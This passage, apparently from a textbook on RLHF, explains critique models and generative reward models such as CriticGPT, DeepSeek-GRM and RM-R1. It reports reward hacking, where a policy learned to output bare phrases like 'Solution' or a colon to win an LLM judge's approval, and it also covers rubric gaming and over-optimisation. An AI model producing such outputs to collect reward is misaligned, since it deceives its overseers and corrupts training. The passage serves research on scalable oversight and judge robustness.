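A critique does not help a rater find a flaw that the model detects but leaves out. Saunders and colleagues could look for such flaws because they had trained each model both to classify answers as flawed or not and to write critiques.

They compared two ways of choosing the better of two answers to the same question. The first used the model's probability that an answer was flawed, which measures *discrimination*. In the second, the model criticised each answer, a person judged whether the criticism was valid and how serious it was, and the answer with the less serious flaw won. They measured how often the chosen answer beat the first of the pair. A perfect method would score 75%, because it would keep the first answer half the time, which counts as a tie worth half a win, and otherwise choose a better one.

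Choosing summaries by the predicted probability of a flaw worked better than choosing them by critiques. Larger models wrote more helpful critiques, but the gap between the two methods stayed about the same size. Saunders and colleagues conclude that even large models may have relevant knowledge that they don't put into their critiques.

The gap may also arise because a model can pick the worse answer without finding anything wrong with it, for example by recognising the style of a labeller whose summaries usually had flaws. The model would then have no specific flaw to state in a critique. On artificial tasks, the gap appeared in a logic puzzle, but critiques did better than the flaw probability on addition and reading-comprehension questions.

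McAleese and colleagues later had the same problem with code. They trained classifiers to tell whether a program contained a planted bug. In the 10% of cases where the largest classifier was most confidently wrong, their critique models caught the bug about 54% of the time. A classifier's accuracy is therefore not an upper limit on what critiques can point out. They left the question of how much goes unstated to later work.

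### How OpenAI trained CriticGPT

Saunders and colleagues trained their models by imitation alone. Two years later, CriticGPT started from a GPT-4 model and was trained with the full RLHF pipeline on programming answers from ChatGPT's training data.

Contractors first planted bugs in code, such as the shared list in `n_lists`. They had access to a critique model and were supposed to check that it missed each bug in at least one of three attempts. OpenAI did not strictly enforce this requirement, but it made the bugs noticeably harder to find.

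The same contractor then compared four critiques of the sabotaged code, three from models and one that was the contractor's own description of the bug. The contractor used seven-point scales to rate whether each critique mentioned the planted bug, whether it missed anything serious, whether it contained nitpicks or invented problems, and how good it was overall. Comparing critiques is normally difficult because a rater who has overlooked a bug can't tell which critique missed it too, but this contractor already knew about the planted bug.

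McAleese and colleagues then used the overall rankings to train the reward model for PPO. To see how much the planted bugs mattered, they trained other versions of the critic using only comparisons of critiques of unmodified code. These did far worse on both planted and natural bugs. The researchers suspect that raters disagreed more without a known bug to refer to, which produced a worse reward model. GPT-4, not human raters, scored this test, so it is weaker evidence than the main results.

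PPO on its own produced cautious critiques that made fewer false claims but could also miss more. OpenAI therefore added a search when the model is in use. The search program opens a quotation in the critique, which forces the model to choose a passage of the answer and comment on it. It samples four versions, keeps the two that the reward model scores highest, and forces a further quotation in each. After four rounds it has produced 4 + 8 + 8 + 8 = 28 critiques, and it picks the one with the highest value of

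$$r + b\,h$$

where $r$ is the reward model's score, $h$ is the number of highlighted passages and $b$ is a bonus for each. Suppose one critique has two highlights and a score of 1.0, and another has five highlights and a score of 0.7. (These numbers are invented.) With a bonus of 0.05, the totals are 1.10 and 0.95, and the short critique wins. With a bonus of 0.2 they are 1.4 and 1.7, so the long one wins. Changing one number thus makes the critiques longer or shorter without any retraining. The standard version of CriticGPT highlights four passages on average.

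### What CriticGPT caught

McAleese and colleagues tested CriticGPT on planted bugs and on natural ones that a contractor had already found in ChatGPT's answers. On planted bugs, raters preferred its critiques to those of human contractors more than 80% of the time. The margins on natural bugs were smaller:

| Comparison on natural bugs | How often raters preferred the first |
|---|---|
| CriticGPT against contractors | 62.8% |
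| Contractors with CriticGPT against contractors alone | 60.4% |
| CriticGPT against ChatGPT | 62.7% |

The contractors had a median of five years' experience with Python and took about 50 minutes per critique. Even so, both CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT caught substantially more of the planted bugs than the contractors did. McAleese and colleagues think this was mainly because the contractors made fewer comments, and secondarily because they didn't know particular libraries well enough. The natural bugs favour people somewhat, because a person had already caught all of them, and the planted bugs resemble CriticGPT's training data. Neither set is a fair sample of the mistakes that raters overlook in practice.

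A third experiment comes closer to that. The researchers ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training answers that a contractor had rated "flawless", most of which were not code. When CriticGPT reported a problem, a contractor reviewed the answer with the critique. In 24% of cases, the contractor said the critique had found a problem that substantially lowered the answer's rating. When a second contractor rated "flawless" answers without critiques, only 6% got a similarly poor rating.

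The difference probably overstates how much the critiques helped. The 24% seems to cover only answers where CriticGPT had reported a problem, and those should be worse than average. If it had reported problems in half of the answers, and all the poor ones were in that half, a contractor without critiques would have marked down 12% of that half. Some contractors may also have believed false critiques, and nobody had an independent record of which answers were flawed to check their ratings against.

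In one experiment, McAleese and colleagues showed contractors pairs of solutions to hard competition problems, where one solution had passed the official tests and the other had failed. Contractors had 20 minutes to pick the passing one without running any code. Giving them critiques of both solutions made no significant difference to their accuracy. The critique model was an early one and did not use the search. The problems were also so hard that ChatGPT had needed many attempts to produce one correct solution, while the critique model had only one attempt to find the mistake. Still, this is the paper's most direct test of whether critiques make comparison labels more accurate.

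### Missed bugs and invented bugs

In one of the paper's examples, CriticGPT finds a real bug but also raises needless complaints. A user asks for a Python function that opens files only inside the directory `/safedir`. ChatGPT's code checks whether the path starts with that text, so it also opens files in `/safedir2`. CriticGPT points out this bug. It then complains that the function opens files only for reading, though nothing the user said suggested this was a problem, and overstates other minor points.

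*Recall* is the share of real problems that critiques catch, and *precision* is the share of their claims that are true. Longer critiques have better recall but also contain more nitpicks and invented bugs. The search bonus controls this trade-off. Contractors working with CriticGPT did better than the model alone at any setting, writing critiques about as comprehensive as its own but with fewer false claims. They started from its draft, often deleting comments and less often adding new ones. So they mostly filtered its comments and were unlikely to catch bugs it had missed.

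McAleese and colleagues did not know which balance would be best for labelling. OpenAI has since picked one for a related product. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, describe a reviewer that comments on proposed code changes, and they say that CriticGPT had not been suitable for deployment. The new reviewer can search the whole codebase and run code, which improved both precision and recall. Where the two conflict, they chose precision, because programmers stop reading a tool that raises too many false alarms. They want comments that maximise

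$$p\,S - V - (1-p)\,F$$

where $p$ is the probability that the comment is right, $S$ is the cost it saves if so, $V$ is the cost of checking it and $F$ is the harm done by a false alarm. Say a real bug would cost 60 minutes, checking takes 10 and a false alarm costs another 20. A comment with an 80% chance of being right is then worth 34 minutes, and one with a 20% chance is worth −14. Comments are worth making above about 38%.

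Programmers changed their code in response to 52.7% of the reviewer's comments. For automated checks during training, Trębacz and colleagues instead recommend catching more bugs even if that means more false alarms, since a false alarm there wastes nobody's time and code with a missed bug can earn reward. Critique-assisted labelling falls between these cases because a person has to read every comment, but the resulting labels are used in training.

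The accuracy of labels depends heavily on how well raters reject a critique model's false claims. Suppose 20 of 100 programs have a serious bug, and a rater working alone catches 8 of them and wrongly faults none of the other programs, for a total of 12 errors. A critique model finds 16 of the bugs but also reports a nonexistent bug in each of 24 sound programs. If the rater accepts every real bug and rejects three quarters of the false reports, there are 10 errors, made up of 4 missed bugs and 6 false reports accepted. If the rater rejects only half of the false reports, there are 16 errors, which is 4 more than the rater made alone.

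*Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024), OpenAI's announcement of CriticGPT, acknowledges that trainers sometimes mislabel answers after reading about problems the critic invented. In a talk on the newer reviewer, Trębacz (2025) said that even very experienced engineers struggle to judge comments on code they don't maintain. She had several times dismissed a comment on her own code and found out that it was right only after looking into it for an hour, which is more time than most raters will have.

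In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) had people check the facts in 1,918 sentences written by the Gemini language model. An AI fact-checker with a search engine was right 87.7% of the time, compared with 80.6% for a majority vote of the raters. On the 280 sentences where the fact-checker was least confident, however, the raters were right 71.3% of the time and the fact-checker 60.5%. Giving only those sentences to the raters, and using the fact-checker's answers for the rest, raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

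Jain and colleagues then gave the raters different parts of the fact-checker's output. Its explanations, labels and confidence made raters rely on it too much. Search results and quoted evidence, shown without a conclusion, helped when the fact-checker was right, did no harm when it was wrong, and brought overall accuracy to 91.3%. As raters became more practised, the benefit disappeared, and the forms of help that steered them towards a conclusion became harmful. Critiques are designed to steer raters towards a conclusion. CriticGPT attaches each comment to a quoted passage, which shows the rater where to look but isn't evidence that the passage is wrong. For code, a failing test that the rater can run might provide the equivalent evidence.

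### The untested step from labels to policy

All of these experiments measure the critiques or the raters. McAleese and colleagues say the ideal experiment would train policies using RLHF with and without critique assistance for the raters, then compare how well the policies write code. They judged this too expensive, and assumed that catching more bugs gives better labels and that better labels give a better policy.

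They also warn that this might fail, because critiques can remove some human biases but may add consistent ones that more labels would not correct. If CriticGPT regularly objected to functions that open files only for reading, and raters regularly agreed, the reward model would learn to give such functions lower scores. The policy would then add write access that nobody asked for. Raters who use the same critique model would tend to share its mistakes instead of overlooking different things, as they probably would if they worked alone.

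The problem that Wen and colleagues studied also arises when raters have critiques, because a policy trained against those raters gains reward from errors that neither the rater nor the critique catches. Trębacz and colleagues watch for a version of this in their own system, where one underlying model both writes and reviews the code. Programmers acted on 46% of the reviewer's comments on code written entirely by the model, compared with 53% for human code. Trębacz and colleagues take this as a sign that the reviewer remains effective, but acknowledge that they have no clean way to measure whether the model is learning to avoid its own checks.

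In June 2024 OpenAI said it had begun work on putting models like CriticGPT into its labelling pipeline. As of October 2026, no one appears to have published a comparison of policies trained with and without critique-assisted labels. Jain and colleagues measured only the raters' accuracy.

The closest test compares sources of labels and involves no critiques. *RLTHF* (2025) trained policies directly on comparisons. On a public set of assistant conversations, labels from GPT-4o gave a win rate of 49.2%, and human labels gave 55.7%. A mixture of AI labels and human labels for a selected 6% of the comparisons did better than either. On a set of summaries, with 7% sent to people, the mixture again did best, although AI labels alone were only a percentage point behind human ones. The source of the labels can therefore measurably affect the policy, by an amount that depends on the task.

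Researchers outside the large laboratories would struggle to run the missing experiment. According to Lambert, collecting human preferences well can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars or more, and as of 2026 no open model comes with both its full human preference data and the methods used to collect it.

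## Reward models that write a critique before they judge

CriticGPT's comments go to people, and the reward model trained on those people's choices still reads an answer once and returns a number. Since 2024, several groups have built reward models that write the critique themselves. Such a *generative reward model* writes out what is right and wrong with an answer, then gives a *verdict*, which is either a score or a choice of the better of two answers. Researchers call an ordinary reward model *scalar* because it returns only a number.

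To judge the `n_lists` function with the planted bug, a scalar model has to get from the code to a score of −0.8 in one pass through the network. A generative model can first write that `[[]] * n` repeats a single list, then use that sentence to reach its verdict. Writing the critique first allows more computation for a hard judgement and gives developers something to read when a score looks odd. It can also introduce a new kind of error, because if the model writes that the n lists are separate, its verdict will probably follow the mistake.

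### Critiques as extra input

Ye, Greenlee-Scott and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Reward Models with Synthetic Critiques*, changed as little as possible. They kept the scalar reward model and added a critique to the end of each answer it read. A separate language model, prompted but not trained for the job, wrote the critiques. The loss is the Bradley-Terry loss with the critiques and a margin added:

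$$L = -\ln \sigma\left(r(x,y_+,c_+) - r(x,y_-,c_-) - m\right)$$

Here $y_+$ is the preferred answer to prompt $x$ and $c_+$ is its critique, while $y_-$ and $c_-$ are the rejected answer and its critique. The logistic function is $\sigma$. The margin $m$ is larger when the rater called the preferred answer "significantly better" than when they called it "slightly better". If the preferred answer scores 2.0 and the rejected answer scores 1.0, a margin of 0.5 raises the loss from 0.31 to 0.47, so training pushes the scores further apart where the rater saw a clear difference.

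This design lets a developer swap one critique writer for another without changing anything else. Ye and colleagues had six language models write critiques for the same 5,000 human-labelled pairs and for the test pairs. They then trained reward models from three starting points: a pretrained 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, a pretrained 35-billion-parameter model from Cohere, and Command R, a version of the Cohere model already trained on a large amount of preference data. The table shows accuracy on the reasoning part of RewardBench, where the model has to distinguish correct code or mathematics from flawed versions.

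| Critique writer | Llama 2 7B | Cohere 35B, pretrained | Command R 35B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.5% | 71.8% | 90.3% |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 43.1% | 73.9% | 74.5% |
| Command R | 58.8% | 78.7% | 87.9% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 66.8% | 71.9% | 84.3% |
| Llama 2 70B Chat | 66.5% | 79.1% | 84.5% |
| Command R+ | 69.9% | 81.4% | 72.8% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 75.0% | 85.3% | 87.1% |

GPT-4 Turbo's critiques added 20 points to the small pretrained model's accuracy and 13 to the larger one's. Critiques from the weakest writer lowered the small model's accuracy from 54.5% to 43.1%, which is worse than guessing. Every writer's critiques lowered Command R's accuracy on reasoning, but GPT-4 Turbo's raised its accuracy on trick questions from 73.9% to 82.5%. The value of a critique also depends on the reward model that uses it. Command R+ was the second-best writer for both pretrained models but the worst for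 Command R.

These reward models were weak, so critiques had a lot of room to improve them. Without critiques, the 7-billion-parameter model ranked 20% of ordinary chat pairs correctly, and GPT-4 Turbo's critiques raised that to only 25%. The leading reward models of the time scored between 86% and 98% on every part of the benchmark.

The advantage shrank with more training data. Ye and colleagues trained the 35-billion model on up to 200,000 pairs, with and without critiques from Command R+. By 200,000 the two versions were about equal on average, although the one with critiques stayed ahead on trick questions. They also estimated how many plain pairs it would take to match 5,000 pairs with critiques:

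| Critique writer | Plain pairs needed | Plain pairs per pair with critiques |
|---|---|---|
| Command R or Llama 2 70B Chat | about 62,000 | about 12 |
| Command R+ | about 90,000 | about 18 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | more than 200,000 | more than 40 |

The paper's headline claim, that one good critique is worth about 40 preference pairs, therefore applies only to the best writer.

The reward model might be copying GPT-4 Turbo's judgement of each answer. To check for this kind of copying, Ye and colleagues had Command R+ score the answers directly from 0 to 10. It scored the better answer higher in only 7% of the reasoning pairs, or 37% if it wrote a critique first. Reward models that read its critiques did so in 70–81%. But the check counted ties as errors, and whole-number scores often tie, so 7% is probably a poor measure of how well Command R+ could tell the answers apart. Ye and colleagues did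 not train a policy with any of these reward models. They assumed that a more accurate reward model would give a better policy, but the experiments on reward variance and on PPO cast doubt on this.

### Learning to write the critique

Ankner, Paul and colleagues (2024), in *Critique-out-Loud Reward Models*, gave both jobs to one network, known as CLoud. It reads a prompt and one answer and writes a critique. A scoring layer like that of an ordinary reward model then turns the prompt, answer and critique into a number. In outline, training adds two losses:

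$$L = L_{\text{score}} + c\,L_{\text{critique}}$$

$L_{\text{score}}$ is the Bradley-Terry loss, $L_{\text{critique}}$ is the usual next-token loss on critiques, and $c$ sets the balance between them. A stronger model writes the critiques that CLoud learns to imitate. CLoud's accuracy on RewardBench was 4.65 points higher than an ordinary reward model's at 8 billion parameters and 5.84 points higher at 70 billion. It also gave better win rates when used to pick answers by best-of-n on ArenaHard, a set of difficult user requests.

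A developer training the strongest model available has no stronger model to imitate. *Self-Generated Critiques Boost Reward Modeling for Language Models* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) therefore introduces Critic-RM, a method in which the model learns from its own critiques. Like CLoud, Critic-RM produces a critique and then a score. To get training data, the model writes several critiques of each answer, each with a provisional score, and the developers keep only those whose scores agree with the human label. If raters preferred A to B, for example, the developers keep critiques that give A 8 and B 5 and discard critiques that give A 4 and B 6. The model then improves the remaining critiques by summarising or ranking them.

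Yu and colleagues treat the critique as a hidden step between the answer and the preference, so the predicted preference is an average over the critiques $z$ that the model might write:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \sum_{z_A,z_B} P(A \text{ beats } B \mid z_A,z_B)\;q(z_A)\,q(z_B)$$

Here $q$ is the probability of writing a given critique. As an invented example, suppose A is the correct `n_lists`, B is the buggy one, and the model finds the bug in 60% of its critiques of B. It gives A a 90% chance of being preferred when it has found the bug and 40% when it hasn't, so its overall probability for A is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.4, or 0.70. If training on filtered critiques raises the share that find the bug to 80%, the overall probability rises to 0.80 without any change in how the model scores.

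The two losses need different amounts of training. A model benefits from seeing many different critiques of the same answer, but a reward model soon overfits to the preference labels. Yu and colleagues therefore put most of the weight on the critique loss at first and gradually shift it to the loss on the score. Critic-RM was 3.7–7.3% more accurate than standard reward models and prompted language-model judges. Yu and colleagues credit the selection of good critiques for its strong performance on new kinds of data. Its critiques also helped models correct flawed reasoning, raising accuracy by 2.5–3.2%. However, *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes the critiques of CLoud and Critic-RM as mainly a by-product of the reward, with little advice on how to repair an answer.

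The filter checks only whether the scores agree with the labels, so it keeps a critique that rejects B for an invented bug as well as one that finds the shared list. The training data can therefore include *spurious correctness*, a correct verdict with an unsound critique.

### Reinforcement learning on the verdict

A reward model that writes text can itself be trained with reinforcement learning. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained DeepSeek-GRM this way in *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling*. The model reads a prompt with one or more answers and writes *principles*, or criteria suited to that prompt. It then critiques each answer against those principles and gives it a whole-number score from 1 to 10. A program extracts the scores from the text, as the model has no scoring layer.

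Liu and colleagues first tested whether the quality of the principles matters. On RewardBench's trick questions, Gemma 2 27B, an open model from Google, was right 59.1% of the time without principles and 64.0% with its own. It reached 68.0% with principles that GPT-4o had written, selected because they had led GPT-4o to the right verdict. GPT-4o scored 76.1% without principles, 75.9% with its own and 77.8% with the selected ones. The selection appears to have used the right answers to the test questions, so the gains from the selected principles show what good principles could add rather than what a developer should expect in practice.

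They then trained Gemma to write better ones. In an imitation stage, the model learned from its own critiques after the developers had thrown out those with wrong verdicts and the questions it always got right. For hard questions they could put the right verdict in the prompt, but then the model sometimes skipped the analysis, especially on reasoning tasks. The next stage was GRPO, with a simple reward:

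$$R = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the best answer gets the highest score}\\ -1 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Scores of 7 and 6 earn the same reward as scores of 9 and 2, and the critique does not affect the reward. Averaged over four benchmarks, accuracy was 66.1% for a version trained only on general instructions, 68.8% after the imitation stage and 69.9% after reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning without the filtered critiques still reached 68.7%. Removing the principles from the full method lowered accuracy to 67.5%.

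In *RM-R1*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) used a similar reward to train a model that compares two answers and ends with "A" or "B". The model first classifies the request. For a chat request, it writes a weighted rubric and explains the weights. For a reasoning problem, it solves the problem itself before comparing the answers with its solution. Chen and colleagues found that reinforcement learning alone did not bring out the model's full ability, so they first trained it to imitate about 8,700 reasoning examples from stronger models such as o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Those models were given the answer people had preferred and wrote a justification for it. A similar practice led to skipped analysis in DeepSeek-GRM, though stronger models may write better justifications. Chen and colleagues then trained the model with GRPO, using a reward of 1 for a right verdict and −1 for a wrong one.

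| Accuracy | RewardBench | RM-Bench | RMB | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best scalar model, 70B | 95.1% | 70.9% | 70.5% | 78.8% |
| Best RM-R1, 32B | 90.9% | 83.9% | 69.8% | 81.5% |
| Scalar model, 8B | 92.5% | 70.1% | 69.3% | 77.5% |
| RM-R1, 7B | 85.2% | 70.2% | 66.4% | 73.9% |

RM-R1's whole lead over the best scalar model comes from RM-Bench, where it was right on 91.8% of the mathematics and 74.1% of the code. The best earlier models had scored 73% and 63%. Solving the problem before judging clearly helps on such tasks, but a developer can often use a verifiable reward for them instead. The better of the two 7-billion-parameter versions of RM-R1 scored lower on average than the 8-billion-parameter scalar model. The models in the table also learned from different data, so writing critiques is only one of several differences between them.

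### Several critiques, one verdict

A scalar model gives the same score each time it reads an answer. A generative one can write a different critique each time, and a developer can combine the verdicts. Suppose three critiques score answers A and B as follows (the numbers are invented):

| Critique | A | B | Better answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finds A clearer | 7 | 6 | A |
| Finds A more complete | 6 | 5 | A |
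| Finds a serious bug in A | 4 | 8 | B |
| Sum | 17 | 19 | B |

A majority vote picks A by two to one. DeepSeek-GRM adds the scores instead, and B wins because the critique that mentions the bug has a wider gap between its two scores than the other critiques do. Adding also gives finer rewards. One critique can only give an answer a whole number from 1 to 10, and if every answer in a group gets a 7, the policy learns nothing from them. The sum of 32 critiques can be any whole number from 32 to 320.

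In Liu and colleagues' tests, accuracy was 67.9% with a single randomly sampled critique, 70.6% with the sum of eight and 71.0% with the sum of 32. A single critique written by always choosing the most likely next token reached 69.9%, so summing 32 critiques added only 1.1 points to the best single-critique result.

If every critique had an independent 68% chance of being right, a majority vote of 31 critiques would be right about 98% of the time. The measured gain is much smaller, so critiques of the same answers must mostly be right or wrong together. A model that overlooks a shared list in one critique tends to overlook it in the next.

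Liu and colleagues improved accuracy more by choosing which critiques to count. They trained a *meta reward model*, a scalar model that predicts whether a critique has led to the right verdict, and added up scores only from the half it rated highest. With 32 critiques, this raised accuracy to 72.8%. Using only the top-rated critique gave 71.5%, which was still better than adding up all 32. The meta reward model's training labels were based on whether the verdicts were right, so it could also learn to favour unsound critiques that happen to reach the right verdict. *ReflectRM* (2026) includes a prompt for comparing the text of the critiques instead, in which a judge decides which of two is more insightful, accurate, fair and well reasoned.

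### How a scalar model does on the same data

Most of the reported gains come from comparing models that differ in size, starting point and training data. Liu and colleagues removed much of this difference by training a scalar model, DeepSeek-GRM and their own version of CLoud from the same Gemma model. They trained each on all the data its design could use. One of their benchmarks, PPE, has one part based on human preferences and another based on checkable correctness.

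| Accuracy | RewardBench | PPE, preferences | PPE, correctness | RMB | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar | 81.7% | 68.3% | 66.7% | 57.9% | 68.6% |
| CLoud | 82.0% | 67.1% | 62.4% | 63.4% | 68.7% |
| DeepSeek-GRM, one critique | 86.0% | 64.7% | 59.8% | 69.0% | 69.9% |
| 32 critiques | 88.5% | 65.3% | 60.4% | 69.0% | 71.0% |
| 32 critiques, meta reward model | 90.4% | 67.2% | 63.2% | 70.3% | 72.8% |

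A new version of CLoud beat a scalar model by 0.3 points on RewardBench, whereas Ankner and colleagues had reported a lead of about 5. This suggests that the gain depends heavily on the setup, but it doesn't refute the original result, because the new version used a different starting model and different data.

The scalar model scored highest on both parts of PPE, even against 32 critiques and the meta reward model, and it needed only one pass per answer. Liu and colleagues suggest that scalar models pick up hidden features of reasoning problems that a critique would have to work out explicitly. They also point out that the scalar model did much worse on other tests, as the RMB column shows. It is hard to say which result matters more for RLHF. RewardBench is one of the two tests where DeepSeek-GRM gained most, but higher scores on it have not reliably led to better policies.

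### What a written judgement costs during training

A developer runs the judge a few thousand times for a benchmark, but in reinforcement learning it has to run on every answer the policy writes. Suppose a batch has 1,024 answers of 500 tokens each, and each critique is 400 tokens long (invented but ordinary lengths). The policy generates 512,000 tokens. A scalar reward model only reads them and generates none. A generative reward model generates about 410,000 tokens if it writes one critique per answer and 3.3 million if it writes eight, which is over six times as many as the policy.

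Liu and colleagues say that generative reward models are far less efficient than scalar ones of the same size, which hinders their large-scale use in reinforcement learning. Generating eight critiques in parallel takes little longer than generating one, but uses eight times the computation. Liu and colleagues suggest that writing and storing the principles in a separate stage before the critiques might improve efficiency.

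A judge that only compares two answers at a time is also hard to use with GRPO, which needs a reward for each answer in a group. Comparing every pair in a group of 16 answers takes 120 comparisons. A developer can avoid this by comparing each answer with one fixed reference answer, but then the reward depends on the quality of the reference. DeepSeek-GRM avoids the problem by giving each answer its own score, and it can score several answers in one critique.

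The extra computation brought only a small gain in accuracy. On the same data, writing one critique per answer raised average accuracy by 1.3 points over the scalar model, but lowered it on PPE as a whole. More critiques can, however, make up for a smaller model. On RewardBench, summing the scores from 32 critiques by the 27-billion-parameter model worked about as well as using a 671-billion-parameter model, trained by the same method, once. This doesn't save computation, because the larger model uses only a small part of its parameters for each token.

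### Answers that fool a written judgement

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) discovered a weakness in language-model judges when a training run collapsed, as described in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*. The policy answered questions, and a 72-billion-parameter language model compared each answer with a reference answer and replied YES or NO, for a reward of 1 or 0. The policy's answers shrank to fewer than 30 tokens while its KL divergence from the starting policy rose sharply. It had learned to write only phrases such as "Thought process:" or "Let's solve this problem step by step.", which the judge kept accepting.

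They then tested ten such inputs on a range of judges, with questions from five datasets covering mathematics and general reasoning. The inputs included a blank space, a colon and the word "Solution" in four languages. None contains an answer, so every YES is a false positive.

| Judge | Average false-positive rate | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 80.6% | 95.1% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 66.8% | 90.9% |
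| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 12.6% | 31.0% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12.4% | 57.7% |
| o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% |

Claude 4 Sonnet did worst with a blank space, which it accepted as a correct answer to 57.7% of the problems in one mathematics dataset. All these judges date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

A low average false positive rate can still ruin a run, since the policy needs only one input that works. On AIME problems, Qwen2.5 72B accepted the word "Solution" alone as a correct answer 90.9% of the time. A policy that solves 30% of these problems gets an average reward of 0.30 for real attempts if the judge grades them correctly, but 0.91 for writing "Solution". Once the policy happens to try this, reinforcement learning will make it more common.

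Ordinary tests don't reveal the problem. Qwen2.5 72B agreed almost perfectly with human judgements of real answers, with a kappa of 0.88 (a measure of agreement beyond chance, where 1 is perfect), and it scored 94.3% on a benchmark for such judges. Real answers rarely consist of just a colon, so tests made of them don't measure how the judge handles one.

In most of these tests, the judges gave only a verdict. Zhao and colleagues also had two judges reason in writing first, and took the majority of five verdicts. The false-positive rate of Qwen2.5 72B fell from 66.8% to 50.9%, but that of the 7B version rose from 12.6% to 40.4%. On general questions the larger judge's rate fell from 51.4% to 5.3%, while on school arithmetic the smaller one's rose from 12.8% to 87.6%. Written reasoning therefore doesn't by itself protect against false positives, though it's unclear whether the reasoning or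 the voting caused the increases, because the two were changed together.

Removing the question from the prompt, so that the judge saw only the answer and the reference, helped much more. On school arithmetic, the larger judge's rate fell from 87.6% to zero. Given the question, a capable model may solve the problem itself, find that its solution matches the reference and reply YES without properly checking the answer. That would also explain why the 32- and 72-billion-parameter Qwen models were easier to fool than those with 7 and 14 billion. But on general reasoning the rate fell only from 62.3% to 50.1%, and many answers of that kind can't be judged without reading the question.

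To fix this, Zhao and colleagues trained a judge on examples of the trick. They had GPT-4o-mini write 20,000 step-by-step solutions, kept only the first sentence of each and labelled them all NO. A typical one states only that solving the problem requires finding the mode, median and average of some donations. They added these to 160,000 ordinary judgements and fine-tuned Qwen2.5 7B on the mixture. The resulting judge had an average false-positive rate of 0.1% and a worst case of 2.9%. It agreed with people slightly better than the 72-billion-parameter model did, with a kappa of 0.90. The training examples included none of the ten test inputs, so the judge had learned to reject more than the specific phrases it was trained on.

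Much of this improvement came from ordinary training. Fine-tuning the same model on the 160,000 judgements alone had already cut the average rate from 12.6% to 1.1%. The extra examples mattered most for the worst case, where that earlier judge's rate was 11.5%. This is still a useful gain, because training a policy involves searching for such cases.

The remedy covers answers that begin well but have no content. Zhao and colleagues leave open whether phrases later in an answer, such as those that make a show of checking the work, can also fool a judge. Judges that write their own criteria can be exploited in other ways. According to *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), a survey, policies may exploit both gaps in a rubric and mistakes in applying it, so that rubric scores rise without better answers. For example, a rubric for the `n_lists` request that required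 short code, a clear name and the right printed output would give the buggy version full marks, and a critique that applied it perfectly would never mention the shared list.

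## Right verdicts with wrong reasons, and what they do to the tuned policy

A judge rewarded only for its verdicts, as DeepSeek-GRM and RM-R1 were, can reach the right verdict for a bad reason. *R-Align*, a study by Lai, Huang and colleagues, gives the example of a user who froze during a presentation and feels terrible. One answer sympathises and offers a few tips in a bulleted list. The other explains the physiology of anxiety and tells the user to practise more. The judge correctly prefers the first answer, but its critique praises the bullet points and never mentions the sympathy.

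This does no harm if the verdict is used only to rank these two answers, but it might in reinforcement learning, because a policy can add bullet points to any answer.

### Counting the sound critiques

Lai and colleagues use three measures. *Label accuracy* $A$ is the share of pairs on which the verdict matches the human label. *Spurious correctness* $S$ is the share of those correct verdicts that come with an unsound critique. The *fidelity score* $F$ is the share of all pairs with both a correct verdict and a sound critique, so

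$$F = A(1-S)$$

RRM-32B, a generative reward model, has a label accuracy of 74.7% on HelpSteer3, a set of comparisons in which human reviewers also wrote down their reasons. Its spurious correctness, the share of correct verdicts with an unsound critique, is 59.0%. Its fidelity score, the share of all pairs with both a correct verdict and a sound critique, is therefore 0.747 × 0.410, or 30.6%.

A meta-judge, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, decides whether the judge's critique is sound by reading it next to a reference critique of the same pair. It picks out the points in the reference that decided the comparison, such as a calculation error, and checks whether the judge's critique includes them. If the deciding point is a calculation error and the judge's critique is about tone instead, the critique fails even if the verdict is right. A critique that only calls an answer "more detailed" also fails.

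Lai and colleagues tested 20 judges. On HelpSteer3, the judges' label accuracy ranged only from 72.5% to 79.9%, while their spurious correctness ranged from 5.6% to 59.0%. Two versions of RM-R1 were within two points of each other in accuracy, but their spurious correctness was 32.9% and 50.7%. Reasoning at length before answering usually lowered spurious correctness, from 20.5% to 11.7% for GPT-5 and from 44.8% to 34.9% for a small Qwen model. For DeepSeek-V3.2, however, it rose from 24.9% to 29.5%.

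### Two judges with the same accuracy

To see whether this matters for tuning, Lai and colleagues chose two judges, RRM-32B and the general-purpose language model Qwen3-14B, that score about the same on ordinary benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Accuracy, Qwen3-14B | Accuracy, RRM-32B | Spurious, Qwen3-14B | Spurious, RRM-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 74.1% | 74.7% | 40.0% | 59.0% |
| RewardBench 2, as pairs | 87.9% | 88.5% | 20.1% | 36.7% |
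| PPE, preferences | 65.2% | 65.1% | 36.9% | 62.4% |

They then used each judge to train the same policy, Qwen3-8B, with PPO and identical settings. The prompts came from Chatbot Arena, and another model had already written a reference answer to each. The judge compared the policy's answer with the reference, and the policy received +1 if the judge preferred its answer and −1 otherwise. An answer also received −1 if it was more than 60% longer than a short reference or more than 40% longer than a long one. The critique itself was not part of the reward.

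The reward rose steadily under both judges. With Qwen3-14B as the judge, the policy's average score on tests of reasoning, code, instruction following and general requests kept improving. With RRM-32B, the average rose less and then fell sharply. This fall is over-optimisation, and it could not be predicted from the reward curve or the judge's benchmark accuracy.

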